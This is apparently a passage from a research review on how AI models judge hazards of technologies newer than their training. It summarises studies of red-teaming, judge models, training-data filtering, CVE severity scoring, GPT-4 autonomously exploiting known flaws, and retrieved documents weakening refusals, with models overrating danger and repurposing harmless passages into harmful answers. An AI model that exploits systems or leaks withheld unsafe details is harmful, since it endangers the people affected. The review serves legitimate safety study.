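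Developers mostly rely on people to judge whether a model can contribute to a new threat. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines how Anthropic decided that this model could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic based the decision mostly on *red-teaming*, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model and assess its responses. The models failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Red-teaming can find abilities that a fixed test would miss, but it is hard to repeat exactly. It also measures whether a model can help with a new danger more than whether it can recognise one.

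Esvelt suggests using hazards that experts know about privately. Biologists could question each new model in a secure setting. Alternatively, one set of models could explore many lines of conversation while another set, trained by the biologists, checks the transcripts for a particular secret threat. He admits that recruiting experts for every new model would be hard. A list of unpublished hazards would also be dangerous if leaked.

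### Models as judges of specialist harm

Esvelt used models as graders, and developers also use models to judge whether scientific answers are harmful. Such a *judge model* may know the general field but lack the specialist knowledge to tell a dangerous procedure from a useless one. It would then be in a similar position to a model reading the manual of a new DNA synthesiser.

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models with human experts. Three doctoral candidates with expertise in the field independently rated answers to 173 risky scientific questions, spending an average of almost an hour and a half on each. They rated how far someone could carry out the answer in practice, how much dangerous knowledge it added to what was already easy to find, and how harmful it was overall.

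The experts agreed well on the separate ratings but much less on the overall score. Their agreement was 0.81 for practicality, 0.77 for added knowledge and 0.57 for overall harm, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some gave more weight to a workable procedure with minor consequences, and others to a vague description of something catastrophic. If experts with plenty of time disagree about what "harmful" means, a model that answers in a single step is unlikely to settle the question.

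The team then had Gemini 3.1 Pro do the rating task in two ways. In the plain version, the model read the answer and rated it. In the structured version, it retrieved background documents, built a ten-item checklist of what a workable answer would need, and checked the answer against it. To rate added knowledge, it extracted up to ten technical claims and searched for each one. The structured version raised agreement with the experts, on a similar scale, from 0.55 to 0.76 for practicality and from 0.40 to 0.72 for added knowledge.

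Li and colleagues also report a far larger gap on their combined score, where the plain judge reached 0.15 and the structured method 0.77. That comparison overstates the structured method's advantage. The team calculated the experts' combined score with its own formula, which the structured method also uses, while the plain judge worked from a different idea of harm. The separate ratings are a fairer comparison and still favour the checklist and retrieval, but they don't show how much of the gain came from either one.

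In a further test on 200 harmful questions, the team changed critical values in the answers, such as a temperature or a concentration, so that the procedures would no longer work. The structured method's harm score fell by 27%, while the plain judge's barely moved. The team then added safety disclaimers to the original answers without changing the dangerous content. The score from StrongReject, an older method that gives a judge model a rubric, dropped by 54%.

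If a disclaimer can halve a harm score, the safety language that manufacturers put on nearly everything might make a new product look safer than it is to a model reading its product page. The comparison isn't exact, because the judges were rating answers rather than products, and many of the questions concerned substances that governments already regulate. But the judges went wrong because they lacked deep specialist knowledge, and a model assessing a post-cutoff technology will often lack it too.

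The results also make Esvelt's grading look somewhat better, because using a detailed rubric written from an expert report, as his graders did, is closer to the structured method than to the plain one.

### Removing a subject from the training data

Researchers can run a repeatable experiment by filtering the training data. They choose a subject that experts already understand, delete the documents about it, train a model on the rest, and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on the full dataset.

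In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied models kept from learning about biology that could be misused. They wanted to protect *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Someone with the parameters can usually train away refusals, but it should be harder to elicit knowledge that the model never had. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

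The filter flagged any document containing at least two technical terms from a list that another model had extracted from relevant research papers. The strictest version deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A looser version deleted only the flagged documents that a small classifier also identified as relevant. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

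The team tested what the models had learned with questions on harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge. Ordinary multiple-choice scores were misleading because always picking the longest answer got 46% right, so the team kept only the questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone. In a harder version, the team never showed the models the options together, and checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would get 25% in either version.

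| Training data | Multiple choice | Options shown separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, then the looser one in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering worked without noticeably damaging general ability. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, they scored about half as far above chance as the unfiltered model. They may have learned something from documents that slipped through, inferred some answers from general biology, or become good at guessing. We can't tell which from the scores, but inference from general biology would be the interesting explanation for new technologies.

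The team found further evidence that the tests partly rewarded guessing. It trained some filtered models on false biology documents, expecting their scores to fall, but many rose. The team suspects that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

The filtered models resisted relearning the filtered-out knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back. For the purposes of this experiment, these results are good evidence that the knowledge was missing rather than suppressed.

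### Supplying the missing facts in context

O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models the information that the filter had removed. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. Each model answered once without the abstract and once with it.

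The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when the abstract was in context. Filtering the training data therefore gave little protection once a document supplied the answer, which supports the earlier doubt about treating a weak model's ignorance as a safeguard.

The experiment does not show whether the models could tell that an abstract was dangerous. The team never trained them to follow instructions or refuse requests, so they had not learned to respond cautiously. Finding an answer in an abstract is also much easier than using the abstract to carry out a complicated procedure. A more relevant experiment would give a filtered model the same abstracts and ask it which ones described something hazardous.

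A method called *circuit breaking* did block the use of the abstracts. It trains a model so that text on a forbidden subject disrupts its internal processing but other text does not. Models trained this way did badly on the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But the method needs examples of the forbidden subject, so, like refusal training, it doesn't cover unknown hazards. It also failed against further training on the subject combined with the abstracts.

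Filtering could still be useful to a company that controls access to its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data and keeping it in a separate database that only trusted users can search. This works only for knowledge the company holds, because a technician who already has the synthesiser's manual doesn't need the database.

### Whether a model needs bad examples to recognise bad things

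Removing everything about a danger from a model's training data may also make the model worse at noticing that danger, as an older experiment on offensive language suggests. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text after removing different amounts of "toxic" text, which an automatic classifier had marked as profane, explicit, insulting or threatening. They then trained every model on labelled examples of toxic language and tested how well it identified new ones.

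The strictest filter removed 39% of the documents. It roughly halved the models' tendency to produce toxic text, but also made them about 5% worse at recognising such text. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on two of the four test sets, but it fell from 84.2% to 75.6% on the last round of DynaHate, which people wrote to fool classifiers. So the filtered models could still recognise most of the obvious cases but had more trouble with the difficult ones.

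Having less data probably doesn't fully explain the loss. When Longpre and colleagues instead removed more than half of the documents for low quality, recognition improved slightly. The best results came from a reversed filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of documents. That model was also the most likely to generate toxic text.

This seems to conflict with the success of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as a scientific fact found in a few documents. It works less well for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, because a model can pick those up almost anywhere and may need bad examples to learn what to avoid. This explanation also covers later work by Maini and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained without harmful text sometimes resisted disguised requests less well, even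 after safety training.

The explanation is plausible, but O'Brien and colleagues present it as speculation. It is also unclear how it applies to recognizing hazards, which takes both facts and tendencies. To warn about the battery, a model has to know that certain cells give off gas, and it must also tend to look for such problems when the user has asked only about brackets. A model that lacks facts about a new product may still have learned to be careful from thousands of older accident reports.

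### How a removed subject differs from a new one

A filtered model lacks some background knowledge that an ordinary model can use to reason about a new technology. The keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which was deliberately set to delete too much rather than too little, removed about one document in twelve, including ordinary biology that would help a model reason about the missing subject. When a new battery comes out, a model still has all the chemistry and fire science it learned in training, so experiments with filtered models may underestimate how much a model can infer about a new product.

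In other ways, the filtered model has an easier task than a model judging a technology newer than its cutoff. Filters always miss some material, while a product launched next year can't have leaked into this year's training data. The filtered model's training data also covers the period the removed subject comes from, so it avoids the poorer prediction that Thomas and colleagues found on text newer than a model. Longpre and colleagues found that further training on examples from the right period does not fully fix this kind of problem. Each year of mismatch between a model's web text and the test still lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points. That is a small loss per year, and the tasks, such as sorting news articles by publisher, were unrelated to hazards.

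Retrieval can also help more when information was removed from the training data than when the technology is new. Every fact deleted from the *Deep Ignorance* training data still exists in a published paper, and the experiment gave the model the right abstract. For a battery that went on sale last month, there may be no such document. Esvelt's twelve participants could all search the web, but the report that would have corrected them was not online yet.

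A better experiment would combine the two designs. A team could pick an older product with a known fault, such as a recalled battery, and remove every report of the fault from the training data while keeping material on general chemistry. The team could then train the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, give it only the original product page, and ask it for help installing the product. Adding the first incident report to the context, and later the recall notice, would show how much evidence the model needs before it warns the user.

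## Tests on software vulnerabilities disclosed after training

Software security already has the dated records that such an experiment needs. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner never allowed, such as hand over customers' data. Publicly known vulnerabilities have a written description with a publication date, and experts often add a severity score some weeks later. A researcher can pick only flaws that became public after a model's knowledge cutoff, show the model the descriptions, and compare its answers with the experts' scores. This is called a *time-split test*, and the model can't have memorised the answers because every item is newer than its training data.

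These tests closely resemble the situation of the programmer with the three-week-old package. The main difference is that in the tests, somebody has already found the flaw.

### How a vulnerability gets its score

A known vulnerability normally gets an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, such as CVE-2024-0003, and a short description. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then add labels. They did so for nearly every record until April 2026, according to Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*. One label gives the type of weakness. Another gives the severity under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for which the analyst chooses a value for each of eight base metrics. In version 3.1 these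 are:

| Base metric | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Where the attacker has to be | Network, adjacent network, local, physical |
| Attack Complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low, high |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high |
| User Interaction | Whether someone else has to do something, such as open a file | None, required |
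| Scope | Whether the damage reaches beyond the flawed component | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality | How much private data the attacker can read | None, low, high |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | None, low, high |
| Availability | How far the attacker can stop the system working | None, low, high |

A fixed formula turns these values into a score from 0 to 10. If the programmer's package runs any code hidden in an uploaded file, an attacker can reach the website over the internet and, without an account or anyone's help, read, change or delete everything the package handles. The scope is unchanged and all three impacts are high.

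1. Each high impact has a weight of 0.56. The formula combines them as 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915 and multiplies the result by 6.42, which gives 5.87.
2. The weights for the attack itself are 0.85 (network), 0.77 (low complexity), 0.85 (no privileges) and 0.85 (no user interaction). Their product, multiplied by 8.22, is 3.89.
3. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

If only the website's administrators can upload files, the attacker needs high privileges, and the weight for privileges drops from 0.85 to 0.27. Step 2 then gives 1.23, and the score is 7.2. If anyone can upload a file but an employee has to open it, the score is 8.8.

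Scores of 9.0 and above count as Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, and anything lower as Low, so a single detail about who can upload files moves this flaw from Critical to High. The calculator that Dixit and colleagues wrote reproduced the official score for all 86,870 records in their dataset, so any disagreement between a model and the analysts is about the eight values rather than the arithmetic.

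### Results before and after the cutoff

In *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues found that model performance was slightly better on new vulnerabilities than on those covered in the training data, the opposite of what one would expect. They presented the paper at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

The team tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose knowledge cutoffs fall between August and November 2023, on 192 vulnerabilities from before that period and 192 from after it. For each one, the models received the description and any other public text the team had collected, such as security advisories. The comparison therefore keeps the context roughly constant and varies what the model might remember.

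The models did not give CVSS scores. They answered four questions from a framework that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses to decide which flaws need attention soonest:

- **Exploitation:** is anyone using the flaw, or has anyone shown how to?
- **Automatable:** can an attacker automate the attack?
- **Technical Impact:** how much of the system does the attacker gain?
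- **Mission and Wellbeing:** how badly could an attack hurt the organisation or people?

CISA had published answers to the first three. For Mission and Wellbeing, the team wrote an imaginary organisation with high, medium or low stakes into the prompt and graded the models against that level.

The experiment used 12 styles of prompt, with three runs of each, for a total of 124,416 queries. The team graded the answers by F1 score, which is 1 for perfect answers and falls when a model raises false alarms or misses real cases. The average score across all 144 combinations of model, prompt style and question was 0.39 for the older vulnerabilities and 0.44 for the newer ones. The best combination, Gemini reasoning step by step about exploitation, scored 0.77 on the older vulnerabilities and 0.82 on the newer ones.

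The average difference could be due to chance. Its p-value is 0.075, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.09. The calculation also treats the 144 combinations as independent, although they all share the same 384 vulnerabilities.

Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that outdated training data explains the pattern. Information about a flaw changes as attackers refine their methods and developers release fixes, so a model may have learned several conflicting accounts of an old flaw, while for a new one it has only the text in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues found that old copies of web pages accumulate in training data, which makes this explanation plausible, but Al Haddad and colleagues did not test it. A simple test would be to check whether models do worst on old flaws whose records changed a lot.

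Errors in the official labels could produce the same pattern. CISA's data lists no exploitation for CVE-2019-2861, but the public archive Exploit-DB contains at least a demonstration of an attack. A model that drew on the demonstration from its training data would be marked wrong for a correct answer, and this can happen only with flaws old enough to appear in that data.

The results for Mission and Wellbeing also cast doubt on memory as an explanation. The correct answer depended on the imaginary organisation, so no training data could have contained it. Yet Gemini did worse on this question for newer vulnerabilities with all 12 prompt styles. The two sets presumably differed in some other way, such as how much their descriptions revealed.

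The safest reading is that once these models had a description of the flaw, it mattered little whether they had also read about it in training. They were not good at the task in either case, as both averages fall below 0.5, the bottom of the team's moderate range.

### How text changes over time

Models can also struggle with new vulnerabilities because the text itself has changed. The small models that Thomas and colleagues trained on single years of web text predicted later years less well than earlier ones. To compare years fairly, the team calculated an *excess loss*:

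ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The team measured how well models trained on text from one year predicted text from another. Some years are harder to predict than others, so the team subtracted the error of a model trained on the test year itself. The excess error grew smoothly as the gap between the training and test years widened, which suggests that a model's ability to predict new text declines gradually rather than failing at the cutoff.

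In three large collections of web text, all starting in 2013, documents got longer over time, and the mix of subjects and parts of speech moved steadily away from that of 2013. By one measure of meaning, a single collection changed over the years about as much as two separately filtered collections differ from each other. Not all of this reflects changes in how people write, since the sharpest change in subject matter came in 2017, when the organisation that gathers the pages began to cover many more websites.

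Thomas and colleagues also built a severity task from 116,711 vulnerabilities published between 2019 and 2025. A model passes an item only if it gets all eight base metrics right. The main results pool this task with 11 others, so they are evidence about drift in general, not severity in particular. Across 19 open models, the older a test was, the worse it predicted a model's score the following year. Using only the latest year's score, instead of the average of all past years, cut the prediction error by about a third. A developer who tests a model on vulnerabilities from several years ago will therefore get a poor estimate of how it handles new ones.

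Models don't always score lower on newer material. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did worse on newer scientific papers when they had to match citations to sources, but better on questions about newer news articles. The news articles all date from 2020 or earlier, long before both models' cutoffs, so the cutoff cannot explain the improvement. The gap of 0.04 that Al Haddad and colleagues found could also be ordinary variation unrelated to the cutoff.

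The most useful result on vulnerabilities comes from a test in which the team *fine-tuned* Llama 3.1 8B (trained the finished model further on a set of examples) to name the weakness behind a vulnerability. With the same number of examples, taking them all from the most recent year instead of from all earlier years raised accuracy on the next year's vulnerabilities by an average of 2.63 percentage points. The gain was small but appeared in every year the team tested.

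### Small models tested on newer records

Dixit and colleagues used a strict time split to test severity scoring. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on vulnerabilities from 2022 and 2023. They then had it label 36,325 vulnerabilities from 2024 using only their descriptions. For comparison, they trained a much simpler program that weighs only the words and word pairs in a description.

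| Correct on 2024 vulnerabilities | Fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini | Word-weighing program |
|---|---|---|
| Severity tier | 69.9% | 67.1% |
| Type of weakness | 70.9% | 67.2% |
| All eight base metrics | 48.8% | 44.1% |

The simple program has no background knowledge, yet it came within five points of the language model on every measure. Much of this task must therefore consist of matching standard phrases to standard scores. This is the vocabulary route described earlier, and it suits CVE descriptions because their writers use a fairly fixed vocabulary.

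The time split covers only the fine-tuning examples. Microsoft had already trained Phi-3.5-mini on other text, which may have included some vulnerabilities from early 2024. Any such exposure probably helped little, since the model did very badly on the same task before fine-tuning.

In about a quarter of cases, the fine-tuned model got exactly one metric wrong, most often Privileges Required. For example, the description of CVE-2024-0003 mentions an administrative service, from which NIST's analysts apparently concluded that an attacker needs high privileges. They scored it 7.2. The description also mentions a "malicious user", and the model assumed that no privileges were necessary. It got the other seven metrics right, but its score was 9.8. Its assumption about privileges is the same mistake as assuming a value for the rust remover's missing beam divergence.

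The model made such guesses more often when descriptions were short. It chose the right severity tier for 61.7% of the shortest quarter of descriptions and for about 74% of the longer half. Some of the shortest gave little more than a product name and a type of flaw. Descriptions of a technology released last month will often be just as brief.

*VLAI* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2025) reports a higher figure. It describes a free service of the same name, run by Luxembourg's Computer Incident Response Center, that predicts a vulnerability's severity tier from its description. The team recorded VLAI's predictions for recent vulnerabilities that had no score yet, then waited for the official ratings. About 85% of the predictions matched, and most of the rest were one tier off. The paper does not give the number of vulnerabilities tested.

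VLAI's training data could not have included the official scores, because they did not exist yet. But the team retrains the model every day, so its training data is never far out of date. When one flaw affects several packages, the vulnerability descriptions also repeat each other, sometimes almost word for word, so a model retrained daily can learn from one copy before it rates the next. The 85% is therefore good evidence for a service that updates constantly, but weaker evidence for an assistant whose training ended nine months ago. It is also not comparable with Dixit and colleagues' 69.9%, because the vulnerabilities were different.

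Many published accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well a model will do on future vulnerabilities. Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, reviewed 23 studies and found that accuracy was not stable from one period to another. They recommend time-split tests because randomly dividing records from the same period cannot show how well a model will do on later ones.

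### Models overrate the danger

Nearly all the language models in these tests erred towards alarm. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, again on 384 vulnerabilities. This time they combined each model's four answers into a decision, ranging from monitoring the flaw to fixing it at once. All four models raised false alarms more often than they missed urgent cases. False alarms outnumbered correct decisions for every model except Gemini, which produced 11,900 false alarms and 22,200 correct decisions.

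Before fine-tuning, Phi-3.5-mini gave more extreme ratings. In a sample of 2,000 vulnerabilities, it rated 62.4% Critical, compared with 13.3% in the official ratings. It rated only nine Medium, although nearly half officially were. Its accuracy was 20.8%, while always answering "Medium" would have scored 47.5%.

The untuned model's eight metrics were a better guide to severity than its stated rating. Its stated score matched the one calculated from those metrics in only 3.4% of cases. When Dixit and colleagues ignored the stated severity and calculated it from the metrics, accuracy rose to 43.5%. The checklist in *SciHazard* improved judgements of harm in a similar way.

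Fine-tuning reduced the bias but did not remove it. The tuned model labelled 7,568 vulnerabilities Critical, while the database had 4,800. It also gave 23% of those 4,800 a lower rating, so fewer than half of its Critical labels were right. Dixit and colleagues found that when a description names a notorious weakness, the model tends to give that weakness's usual score, even if another sentence describes limits on the damage. Training text may encourage this, because people probably write far more about disastrous flaws than about trivial ones.

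Bonhomme and Dulaunoy consider slightly overrating severity preferable in security, which is reasonable for a single flaw. It is less reasonable for a team with hundreds of flaws to fix, because the team can't use the ratings to decide where to start if most of the flaws are rated critical.

These results don't show that the models would be overcautious in conversation, because the prompts identified the flaws as vulnerabilities. A model that rates every known flaw as critical might still give no warning when a programmer asks it to install an unfamiliar package. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may judge severity better.

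### What a description let GPT-4 do

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) measured ability instead of judgement. The researchers collected 15 *one-day* vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that some systems have not yet fixed. They connected GPT-4 to software tools and told it to attack copies of the affected programs in an isolated environment. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, failed to exploit any of the flaws.

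| GPT-4's attempts | Exploited at least once in five tries |
|---|---|
| All 15 flaws, with the CVE description | 87% |
| The 11 flaws disclosed after its cutoff, with the description | 82% (9 of 11) |
| All 15 flaws, without the description | 7% (1 of 15) |

These rates count a flaw as exploited if any of five tries worked. A single try with the description succeeded 40% of the time. With so few flaws in the test, one more success or failure changes the overall rate by about seven points. GPT-4 could also search the web, so the description may not have been its only source of help. Even so, these problems can't explain a gap as large as the one between 87% and 7%.

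Eleven of these flaws were disclosed after GPT-4 was trained, but this made little difference. A one-paragraph description of the flaw supplied most of the missing information. Without the description, GPT-4 located the right flaw in a third of cases but exploited only one of those.

The 7% success rate without the description is now out of date. In November 2024, Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. An attacker with a later system may not need a description of the vulnerability.

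The result for post-cutoff technologies agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' finding from filtered models that a model's ignorance is no safeguard once a document supplies the missing facts. Fang and colleagues asked GPT-4 outright for attacks and recorded whether they worked, so the experiment does not test whether GPT-4 recognised the danger.

### Descriptions that already contain the answer

Experts write a CVE description after investigating the flaw. If the description states that remote attackers can run their own code, several of the eight CVSS base metrics are already determined. A model that answers "Critical" after reading it has shown that it can turn an expert's conclusion into a label, which is much easier than reaching the conclusion.

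Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, trained a small language model on finished NVD descriptions. Its scores were off by an average of 0.89 points on other finished descriptions and 1.31 points, or 47% more, on early public reports written before the flaw had a CVE number. The two sets covered different vulnerabilities, so the difference in wording may not account for the whole increase.

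One of their examples of an early report concerns CVE-2023-27537, a flaw in libcurl, a library that many programs use to transfer data. Developers wondered whether several parts of a program could safely share data at once and whether anybody could exploit the problem. They also mentioned set-ups they had not tested. The official description condenses this into a short statement of the affected versions and the fault. Ma and colleagues found that using early reports made predictions worse mostly for metrics about the conditions of an attack, such as the privileges it requires, because nobody had yet written those conditions down in one place.

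VPre, the team's own method designed for early reports, did much better. It first discards irrelevant sentences, then uses a large language model for the four metrics about how an attack works and a small trained classifier for the other four. Its average error on early reports was 0.72 points, and the reports appeared an average of 38 days before the official score. So a useful early judgement is possible, although the large language model's training data may have included some of these flaws, because their records are public.

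The same study also includes a test with harmless items, unlike the severity tests. Ordinary bug reports outnumbered real vulnerabilities by about 38 to 1, and the system had to pick out the vulnerabilities. It missed almost none, and 98% of the reports it flagged were correct, so it raised a false alarm on about one ordinary bug in 1,900. A result this good needs replication, particularly because labels in this field are unreliable. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work that found 749 security reports wrongly marked as ordinary bugs in five public datasets.

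Even an early report is written only after somebody has noticed a problem. If nobody has reported a fault in the programmer's package, the model has to find it in the code or infer the risk from what the package does. The severity tests don't measure how often the model would succeed at either.

### New flaws of old types

Most newly disclosed flaws are new examples of familiar mistakes. In Dixit and colleagues' data, the 100 most common weakness types from 2022 and 2023 account for 91.7% of the vulnerabilities from 2024. The fine-tuned model correctly classified about 77% of the vulnerabilities in those 100 types, but only 7% of the remaining 3,023. Most of the remaining types were rare rather than new, so this result shows more about the effect of having few examples than the effect of novelty. A previously undescribed type would presumably be even harder to classify.

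The same overlap appears in local AI agents, a new kind of program that runs on a user's own computer and acts on its files, browser and stored passwords. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the flaws of one such agent, OpenClaw, and called them "ordinary software faults". One of their examples is a component that unpickles a downloaded add-on, the same danger described earlier for a package that loads saved projects. This supports the hope that a model can use what it knows about old software to judge new software.

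But knowing the type of mistake was not enough to find it. The team wrote search rules for automatic code checkers, based on 229 published OpenClaw flaws, and tested them on 217 disclosed later. The new rules caught 67% of these with one checker and 75% with another. The checkers' standard rules caught only 22% and 14%, because they lacked the patterns in which old mistakes appear in this kind of program. The specialised rules also raised so many alarms on current code that people had to sort through them by hand. A language model might be more flexible than the fixed rules tested here. Still, a model that knows every common mistake could plausibly miss one because it doesn't know how that mistake appears in a new kind of program.

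Software vulnerabilities are fairly easy to judge compared with other post-cutoff technologies, because software flaws have a standard list of types and decades of shared vocabulary. The mirror bacteria in Esvelt's experiment had no comparable list, and a home battery with a new chemistry may fail in a way that has no name in any database.

### Severity and the harm of a request

A severity score describes only the flaw itself. If the programmer's package has a flaw that scores 9.8, the score is the same whether a user asks which version fixes it or asks for a working attack on a company that has not updated. A model that refused requests because of a high score would withhold help from defenders when they need it most.

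A low or missing severity score doesn't prove that a flaw is harmless either. ACIDRain, one of the 15 flaws in Fang and colleagues' experiment, has no official severity rating, yet attackers used a form of it in a $50 million robbery of a cryptocurrency exchange.

The base score also leaves out how likely an attack is and what the affected system does. *Prompting the Priorities* reports that between 2% and 7% of vulnerabilities are exploited. The same flaw matters more in a power station than in a leisure centre. The Mission and Wellbeing question covers this difference in setting, and it is the closest of the four questions to the one a model faces in a real conversation. The models in the time-split test did badly on it even though the prompt described the organisation. With their best prompts, Gemini reached only about 0.47 and GPT-4o mini about 0.27, their lowest results on any of the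 four questions.

Official scores have become scarcer as well. NIST could not keep up with new vulnerabilities, and a backlog built up in early 2024. Dixit and colleagues explain that since 15 April 2026 it has scored only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and flaws in software that the US government uses or classes as critical. A model that searches the database for a new flaw will now often find no NIST score, which may mean only that the flaw is waiting to be scored.

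The change will make future time-split tests harder to interpret. If researchers rely on NIST's scores, their test sets will consist largely of flaws that NIST selected because they seemed urgent. A model that overrates every danger would look more accurate on such a set than it is.

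## Experiments on whether retrieved documents weaken refusals

A retrieved document can supply facts that a model lacks, as the CVE descriptions did for GPT-4, and it may also make the model less likely to refuse. Researchers have tested this by asking models the same harmful questions with and without retrieved documents. The questions concern well-known dangers, such as explosives and fraud, that the models' training data already covered, so any conclusion about new technologies is an inference.

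### Harmful answers from harmless passages

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions. Each model first answered from background knowledge alone. Then a search program picked the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and the model was told to answer only from those. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

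Retrieval made eight of the 11 models markedly less safe. Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers rose from 0.3% (fewer than 20 answers) to 9.2% (about 500). Letting the models use their own knowledge as well as the retrieved paragraphs made almost no difference.

To test whether some dangerous information in Wikipedia explained the result, the team had two models judge the paragraphs. A set of five counted as unsafe if both judges flagged at least one paragraph in it. By that standard, 94.7% of the sets were safe.

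| Unsafe answers | No documents | Passages judged safe | Passages judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Mistral-7B (version 0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe passages led to unsafe answers much more often than safe ones did, but they were too rare to explain most of the rise. About 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed passages that the judges considered safe. The gap between the last two columns is also hard to interpret, because most of the unsafe sets were about malware and the subject may have affected the results.

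The 9.2% covers more than dangerous instructions, because the team's 16 categories of harm follow OpenAI's usage policy and include political campaigning, tailored financial advice and practising law without a licence. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in seven of these categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

Gemma-7B appears to get slightly safer when it reads safe passages, but only because it was bad at answering questions from passages. In a separate test on harmless questions whose answers were all in the retrieved passages, it refused 22% of the time, compared with 1.1% for Llama-3-8B, and got only 42.5% right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results are more encouraging, since it had the highest accuracy of the 11 models on the harmless questions and still gave few unsafe answers to the harmful ones.

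### How the harmless passages contributed

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe passages and noticed that the model sometimes repurposed harmless facts. One passage explained why people deny climate change and how to respond to them, and the model used it to write a misleading speech promoting denial. In other cases the model added unsafe details from its own knowledge, although the prompt told it to use only the passages. It had withheld those details when it had no passages.

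Llama-3-8B usually relies on the documents it is given. When given random passages with harmless questions, it answered only 0.3% of the questions correctly, so it was hardly using its background knowledge. Phi-3-Medium answered 28.8% correctly under the same conditions. Llama-3-8B still drew on its own knowledge in some of the harmful answers.

The team suspects that a relevant passage makes a subject seem acceptable to discuss. Safety training mostly consists of direct questions, so refusals may not carry over to summarising sources. This is a guess about the mechanism, and the team says others will need to investigate it.

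Repurposing is the more worrying behaviour for the battery or the DNA synthesiser. A model can't leak details of a product it never learned about, but it can turn a manual's warnings into instructions for doing what they warn against.

### Separating the answer from the subject

A search program returns whatever matches, so An and colleagues could not control what the passages contained. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer, and tested five open models on 346 of these questions in four conditions. Another Claude model checked whether each reply contained the specific information in the article.

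| Harmful questions answered accurately | Ministral-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 26.0% | 6.4% |
| A document with the answer | 90.7% | 41.3% |
| Documents on the subject, without the answer | 18.8% | 4.3% |
| Random documents on safe subjects | 0.9% | 0.3% |

A document containing the answer had by far the largest effect, raising Ministral's accurate answers from about 90 to 314. Documents on the subject that lacked the answer slightly reduced both models' accurate answers, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that safe passages do harm.

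The first row isn't directly comparable with the others, though. Without documents, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge, while in the other conditions it told the model to use only the documents. This change of instruction could explain the drop from 26.0% to 18.8%. The number of documents also varied, with one article in the condition with the answer and usually three in the other two document conditions.

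The last two rows make a fairer comparison because they use the same instruction and usually the same number of documents. Ministral answered 18.8% of the questions accurately with documents on the subject and 0.9% with random ones. A separate check by GPT-4.1 mini had found that none of the on-topic documents directly answered the question, so most of the extra answers presumably came from Ministral's own knowledge, which is the second behaviour An and colleagues described.

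### Unwillingness and inability

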